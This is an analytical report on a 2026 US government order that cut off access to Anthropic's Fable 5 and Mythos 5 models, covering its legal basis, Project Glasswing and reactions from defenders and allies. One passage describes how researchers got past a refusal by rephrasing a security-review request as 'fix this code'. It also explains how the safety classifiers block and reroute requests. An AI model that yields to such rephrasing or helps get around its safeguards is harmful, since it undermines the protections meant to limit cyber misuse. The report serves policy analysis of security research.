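David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI "czar", wrote that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026).

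Anthropic declined to withdraw the model that afternoon. It is less clear whether it also declined to fix it. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as "fix or remove", but the eventual fix required Anthropic to train a new filter, which it announced on 30 June. In the 90 minutes available, Anthropic could have complied only by removing the model.

Anthropic still had a less disruptive option, which was to pause Fable for a weekend while its staff and the government's went through Amazon's report together. The source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had done so. Anthropic publicly objected to the standard, arguing that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one of them would halt releases across the industry. That is a good argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against a voluntary pause of a few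 days, which need not have bound any other company.

### The report of Chinese access

A second justification appeared on 13 June. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised the matter in conversations about the bypass and the export controls.

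Later reporting supports a more modest version of the story. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would receive the model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

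These reports support the claim that officials distrusted one of Mythos's users and the way Anthropic had expanded the list, but they don't show that a Chinese group used the model. Albergotti's source may have been describing the Korean case loosely, or there may have been another incident.

The Korean case helps explain why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Concern about who those partners were is a better reason to take Mythos away from them than concern about a jailbreak. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic had released Fable, so Amazon's warning may have prompted a decision that part of the government already wanted.

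### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many observers suspected a simpler motive, because the administration had already tried to punish Anthropic once that year.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating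 it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model as essential to national security.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March, under a law Congress wrote to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. The entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

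On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company due process, and that the designation violated the statute. The memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during military operations, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access the models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

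That finding makes it easier to believe that the June export order was retaliation, and so does Hegseth's reaction to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he wrote "every passing day proves why that was the right move," referring to throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon. One official told Axios, "They screwed us," referring to Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.

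There is also substantial evidence that the order was not connected to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. Their denials are weak evidence alone, but the behaviour of the rest of the government partly supports them. By April, Amodei was holding discussions with senior White House officials about Mythos that Anthropic called productive, and, according to news reports, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. Judge Lin treated this cooperation as a sign that nobody really thought Anthropic was a saboteur, and it is equally a sign that the White House had stopped trying to drive the company out. In late June the government also asked OpenAI, which had no feud with anyone at the Pentagon, to limit its next release to trusted partners.

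The most important difference between the two episodes is the evidence behind them. In February the government had no technical basis for the danger it described, but in June it had a report of a working bypass from a competent third party. Anthropic confirmed that the bypass worked, so the dispute was over how much it mattered.

Distrust is therefore a more plausible explanation for the order as a whole than retaliation. On this account, after the Pentagon quarrel and the Korean telecommunications company, officials gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they trusted. One source told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". The lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce its records, which let Judge Lin test its motives, but nobody has tested the motives behind the June order in a comparable way.

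### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions.

Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, the department may impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires for identifying such a technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had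 been no interagency review. He said is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This does not answer the question about section 4817, though it may be right about is-informed letters in general.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS has often sent these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules often follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore says that the form of the June letter is not new, but that its breadth is unprecedented. Mayer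 Brown's lawyers agree. They accept that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but find no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The requirement covers even users that have no link to military intelligence, such as a hospital in Manchester.

The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in America as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but Anthropic employs many foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that the rule might lock out some researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

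All this matters only if Anthropic was exporting something, and it is hard to say what. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

1. The model's weights are the easiest fit, because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But they stay on the servers Anthropic uses when a customer sends a request, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any of its customers.
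2. The model's outputs might count. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack tool could qualify. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters fail to stop such outputs.
3. Access itself might be the export, which is how the department treated it, and this is the hardest position to defend.

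BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to controlled technology, and the bill was still pending when Anthropic received its letter. If BIS already had that power, the House had little reason to pass the bill. The government could reply that legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has, but it would still have to explain why BIS had concluded otherwise in its three advisory opinions.

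Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before he could read the letter. Two specialists who had read it were more critical. Phillips-Robins (2026) argues in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that access to a hosted model is not an export that BIS can restrict. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who described the letter's theory in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (2026), told Fortune that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". The order could also have a First Amendment problem, because courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech.

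Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after international access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company that builds on American AI still faces the same threat.

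The lawsuit therefore did not resolve the main legal question. An order that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge, because the government can lift it before a judge decides.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and to develop a joint way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

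On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed restricted. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk of technology reaching the wrong people, and was satisfied with the safeguards. He kept the right to change the list at any time. It was still unclear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns about jailbreaks, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

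The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic explained that day that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still has nothing useful. In the company's view, Amazon's technique had reached only this safety margin. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

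The 99 per cent figure applies to only one technique. Someone who knows that technique has stopped working will try another, and the figure does not measure how well Fable would resist it.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards.
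- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary review ten days before Lutnick's letter.

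The more original part of the settlement is a proposed scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two but might score quite high on the others, since it apparently consisted of a simple request. Had the scale existed on 12 June, officials and Anthropic would have known which points they disagreed about, though it would not have ended their argument.

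Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Wider access to Mythos, including for foreign partners, remained under discussion.

### What the pause bought

The order did little to improve safety while it lasted. If the risk of misuse is spread evenly over a year, eighteen days without the models removes about a twentieth of it, and only from attackers who could not switch to other models. Anthropic already barred users in China. Anyone who wanted the kind of help shown in Amazon's report could get it from at least eight other models. A short pause would have been much more useful if a universal jailbreak had been published, but nobody had found one. The government may have had intelligence that it has not disclosed.

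The new classifier is a small but more lasting gain. It is unclear how much credit the order deserves for it, because Anthropic might have closed the bypass anyway. The administration says Anthropic would have left the bypass open, while Anthropic says it never refused to act.

The government gained information. Its experts and Anthropic's reviewed Amazon's report together, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and officials got a promise of earlier access next time. None of this required taking the model away from its users. The best defence of the order is that Anthropic would not take the problem seriously until it lost the models. If so, the shutdown worked as pressure, but it mainly hurt customers, including people who used the models to find flaws before attackers did.

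We can test whether officials wanted political cover by looking at how they responded when Anthropic told them, on the first day, that attackers had substitutes. They answered that no other model matched Mythos, which was relevant to its full abilities but not to what the bypass had unlocked. They then kept the order until Anthropic produced a visible repair and a list of promises. This fits officials who needed to show that they had got something, but it also fits officials who sincerely feared a wider bypass and wanted a repair before they relented. One remark points more clearly to political cover. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

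The government clearly gained leverage over other developers. A person familiar with the events told Axios within a day that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies need the government's consent although no law says so. Kessler described the restrictions to Congress as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). When a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, he said more bluntly that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...", though no court has decided whether it does.

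## Project Glasswing and the cost of the order to security defenders

The June order also cut off people from the models they used to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had picked about 200 organisations to use its strongest models for defence through Project Glasswing, its trusted-access programme. How much the shutdown harmed defenders depends partly on how much Glasswing was achieving, and security specialists still disagree about that.

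### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and long tasks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human guidance.

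A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The Linux result is the most worrying for misuse, because breaking into a well-protected system often requires combining several flaws, which few people can do.

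Software had found security flaws on its own before. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the US military research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, competing systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in real open-source projects. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world flaw in late 2024.

Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

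### Who got in, and who decided

Anthropic held the model back because the company had no safeguards that could reliably stop misuse and believed no other developer did either. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start.

The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in free usage, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke it. For most of them, it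 estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

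The US government's role in these choices was informal at first. Anthropic discussed the model with officials from the start, and it says the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. Anthropic also added about 50 organisations to the list that officials had approved, so the two sides may never have agreed on whether the government had a veto.

After the order, the Commerce Department decided by name who could have Mythos 5 from 26 June. Anthropic kept consulting officials about new members even after the department lifted the controls. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) still described the growth of Glasswing as joint work with the government.

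Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a two-tier system in which OpenAI, too, vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Individuals can apply to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The blogger Liu did, and found Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

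Anthropic chose Glasswing members based on how much damage a flaw in their software could cause, whereas a verification programme screens applicants to check that they are honest professionals. According to Axios, organisations that were not chosen spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In October, Anthropic merged the two approaches into one programme with three levels of access, and Glasswing members moved into a level called Specialized Access.

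### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a lot of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because companies tend to fix their own products quietly.

They can check part of Anthropic's scanning of open-source software. Claude models look for possible flaws, outside security firms examine some of the results, and Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each project. A message on an Openwall (2026) mailing list quotes the May figures for reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the current ones on a dashboard.

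| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

So by November maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even that figure is generous. He examined Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 of its 7,349 entries were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that it had withdrawn. Garrity calculated in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000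 possible flaws since early September but only 15 fixes.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of figures and finds that both come from Anthropic. The larger number, 629 on the dashboard, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. The smaller one counts only ledger entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The dashboard figure has since risen by 208 and the ledger figure by 15, so the claim that repairs had nearly stopped depends on using the ledger.

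Garrity's reading of the duplicates is also doubtful. He had warned that if Anthropic withheld its findings, other people would discover the same flaws first, and he took the sharp rise in duplicates as confirmation. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the reports duplicated the company's own other findings. Submitting those was careless, but it doesn't show that other people found the flaws first.

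The evidence better supports his complaint about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had dealt with publicly by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision. Claude also tends to overstate severity. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

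Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. The firms reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and they counted a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer saw no reason to fix it. Stenberg's results show how much work a maintainer may have to do for each useful report, but they come from a single project and can't replace Anthropic's figure.

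Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could credit to Anthropic. He treats this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it is weak evidence because the programme aims to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

Anthropic and its critics agree that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. The backlog starts at Anthropic, before flaws are reported to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them, partly because it lacked people to prepare the reports. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the firms' confirmation, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything, though others had asked it to slow down.

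Companies that repair their own code move much faster because they don't need to persuade a volunteer that the problem is real. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then used the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws.

Volunteers may soon face more pressure. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, but it plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

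### What defenders said they lost

The best-known protest against the June order came from defenders. Alex Stamos, of the security start-up Corridor, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which he and the other signatories sent to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday 14 June. More than 40 people had signed by that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and about 100 had signed by the next day (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026). VulnCheck's chief executive also signed, so doubts about Glasswing's results did not stop people in the industry from wanting the models back.

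The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" for no good reason. They asked that any future rules be based on scientific evaluation and made through a democratic process, and that developers get time to fix a problem before the government acts.

They argue in their letter that the order hurts defenders, but they also wrote that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good", which would mean defenders can't have lost very much. Their position still makes sense if attackers can switch models as easily as defenders can, because the order then prevents almost nothing and even a small loss to defenders is too much.

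Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who signed the letter, described how Amazon's researchers tested Fable in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They gave it code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, which it refused to do. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote repairs, and with some manual work they turned its output into scripts that tested those repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, so a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

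Moussouris had seen export rules impede defenders before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list in terms so broad that they also covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. She served in the US group that spent years negotiating exemptions. This precedent is good evidence that officials can harm defenders unintentionally, though the June order lasted days rather than years.

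Evidence from affected teams is more limited. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Cloud Security Alliance, report that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task. Veracode, which sells code-security products, describes tools like Fable in *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer* as becoming part of the work of detecting flaws and sorting alerts. Neither Moussouris nor the letter's signatories quantify the loss.

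Excluding foreign staff would have hurt defenders even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. American customers would have kept access to the models, but a security team in Chicago could not have let a colleague on a work visa use them.

### Whether eighteen days mattered

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days before the order, so few teams can have depended on them heavily. Older and rival models stayed available, and several of them found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests of Amazon's material. Aikido, another security vendor, argues that defenders don't need Mythos Preview or Fable to do excellent work. The 2,100 repairs with Opus 4.7 support Aikido's argument, because customers made them with a model anybody could buy, in about as long as the shutdown lasted.

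Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence on the other side. If Mythos-class models find several times as many flaws as public ones, defenders who switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 suffered a substantial loss for as long as the switch lasted. The size of that loss depends largely on whether Glasswing members could keep using Mythos Preview, the version they had known since April. Anthropic names only the two newer models in its account of the order, not the preview.

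Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, or some 220 a day. At that rate, losing every Mythos model for eighteen days would have delayed the discovery of about 4,000 flaws if the partners had used nothing else. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the first scan of a program is likely to find the most flaws and because partners did have other models. It could also be too low, because Glasswing had just quadrupled its membership.

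A late discovery does harm only if it delays the repair and an attacker uses the flaw in the meantime. In open-source software, the shutdown probably delayed few repairs. In late May, Anthropic already had more than 21,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported, so there was enough work for June without new discoveries. The loss was more serious for companies that repaired their own code quickly, especially partners that had begun to use Mythos to write the repairs.

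Measuring the loss properly would require weekly figures on repairs from Glasswing's partners before, during and after the shutdown, along with a record of the models they switched to. Anthropic's public ledger doesn't have this data because it covers the company's own open-source scans and leaves out what partners fix in their products. On the available evidence, the eighteen-day shutdown probably did little harm to most defenders and rather more to a few well-equipped ones.

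Approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, under the exemption of 26 June. Fable's users, a much larger group, had to wait until 1 July, and foreign members of Glasswing waited even longer for Mythos 5.

Officials first restored the stronger model to vetted organisations that used it for defence, which suggests that they took the harm to defenders seriously. If they had mainly wanted to quiet complaints, they would probably have started with Fable, which had far more users. But they left out defenders abroad, who had the same need but could not vote.

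### Stricter filters after the return

The order may have hindered defenders more after it ended. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that Anthropic's new filter interrupts routine programming and debugging, which defenders do every day. She added that every American developer now has a reason to make its filters too sensitive, to avoid a similar order.

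The order causes only part of this problem. Fable's filters were strict from the beginning, and an Anthropic manager told Axios on the day of release that they would catch some legitimate security work. Pixee's summary of early tests, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, saw Fable pass routine work such as incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Users still get an answer in such cases.

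Anthropic published the share of attempts at Amazon's technique that the new filter blocks, but its account gives no figure for how many more harmless requests the filter blocks. That number matters because the filter stayed in place after the order ended, and 97 days passed between Fable's return on 1 July and the wider verification programme of 6 October. If the filter reduced Fable's value to defenders by a fifth over that time, it did them slightly more harm than losing the model completely for eighteen days.

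Anthropic has since found ways around the problem for some users. From August, business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. They can't give the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an attack. The company is also working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that professionals who pass Anthropic's verification get looser filters.

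### Defenders outside the list

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200, which is at most roughly one in a thousand.

Choosing members by the importance of their software partly makes up for this. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, even if it has no part in Glasswing, but only once it installs the update. Organisations with old systems and no security staff are slow to do that. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on such "trailing-edge" organisations, which face attackers with better tools and can't use AI defences. Free access to Mythos would not help a clinic much if nobody there could check the model's findings. In August, according to OODA Loop, 116 companies and other bodies, including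 OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a coordinated government effort to fund cyber defence and make it more accessible to hospitals and water plants that lack resources.

Anthropic had deliberately recruited foreign members of Project Glasswing, who had to meet the same security requirements as American members. At the end of June, a foreign water company that had passed every check still could not use Mythos 5 until officials in Washington agreed.

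## Allied governments and the risk of being cut off

Under the June order, a British hospital needed the same kind of US licence to use Fable as a Chinese ministry did. Seventeen months earlier, the Commerce Department had published an export rule that ranked countries by how much Washington trusted them. Allies objected to both the order and the rule, for different reasons.

### The ranking of 2025

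The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned the chips used to train and run large models. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, exporters would have needed a licence to send certain advanced chips or model weights anywhere in the world, and the licensing policy depended on the destination.

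The control on weights was new. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that it covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. By early 2026 Britain's public AI computers could together perform about 21 billion billion operations a second. They would need 55 days at full theoretical speed to reach the threshold, and probably several months in practice.

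The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access (Steptoe counts 19 low-risk destinations, probably because it includes the United States). Companies headquartered in those countries also received it, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Twenty-five embargoed countries, most notably China, faced near-total restriction. Every other country was in a middle tier and had a cap on the computing power it could import.

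The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, so the rule also divided the EU's single market. Allies in that tier were among the rule's strongest critics.

The AI Diffusion Rule left time for objections because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for some parts. The public docket had collected 67 comments by mid-May. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main obligations were due to take effect, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule. It promised a replacement but gave no date or outline, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. Woodward and Rogoyski reported in August 2026 that no replacement had followed.

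The Diffusion Rule would have made it harder for Poland to build large data centres, but a Polish bank could still have used an American model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. The June order did not affect Poland's chip imports, but it cut off the bank. A government in the rule's middle tier could also see where it stood and lobby for a higher tier, whereas the June order had no list of countries to lobby about.

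The rule behind the older system never took full effect, so nobody knows how quickly the department would have handled licences or how often it would have moved a country between tiers.

### The meeting at Evian

The leaders of the G7 countries met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after Anthropic switched the models off. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes two shocks they brought with them. Mythos had shown how vulnerable their computer systems were, and then Washington had denied them the newest American models. They lost access to the model just after they had been given a reason to want it for defence.

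Several delegations raised the problem with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Lutnick, around the opening dinner. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the delegations and officials discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. It also reports that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos to study its implications, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that the EU's cybersecurity agency was already a Glasswing member.

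British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An unnamed administration official called an exemption for another country "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report cited in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

The official was partly right. An exemption for the whole of Britain would also cover British criminals, and if the danger is that any user might get past Fable's safeguards, an alliance offers no protection. But the same reasoning applies to Americans, and it is not a reason to refuse an exemption to a vetted organisation such as a national cyber agency. Ten days later Lutnick exempted vetted organisations, nearly all of them American, so the department evidently did not think exemptions illogical in general.

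The leaders and a dozen technology executives discussed AI over lunch on 17 June. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States could cut off access from one day to the next, according to poweredbyai.app's *World leaders want American AI* (2026). In *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WOKV, he says it is a "good thing" that US officials recognise the danger of frontier models but calls their reaction "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly switched off access, and asked for the two sides' security agencies to start cooperating.

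Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies needed unfettered access to the best models to protect critical infrastructure (Silicon Canals, *The Anthropic shutdown was triggered by a single Amazon safety flag*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said on his way to the meeting that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

The EU was more careful. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the Europeans planned to stay out of the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and to lobby to be recognized as trusted partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to the "mutual interest" of companies that already used each other's technology. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and added that Europe had to catch up.

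Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, did not join other Europeans in blaming Washington. He said officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic had advertised its models' ability to find flaws. Sharka sells an alternative to American models, so he could benefit from the order.

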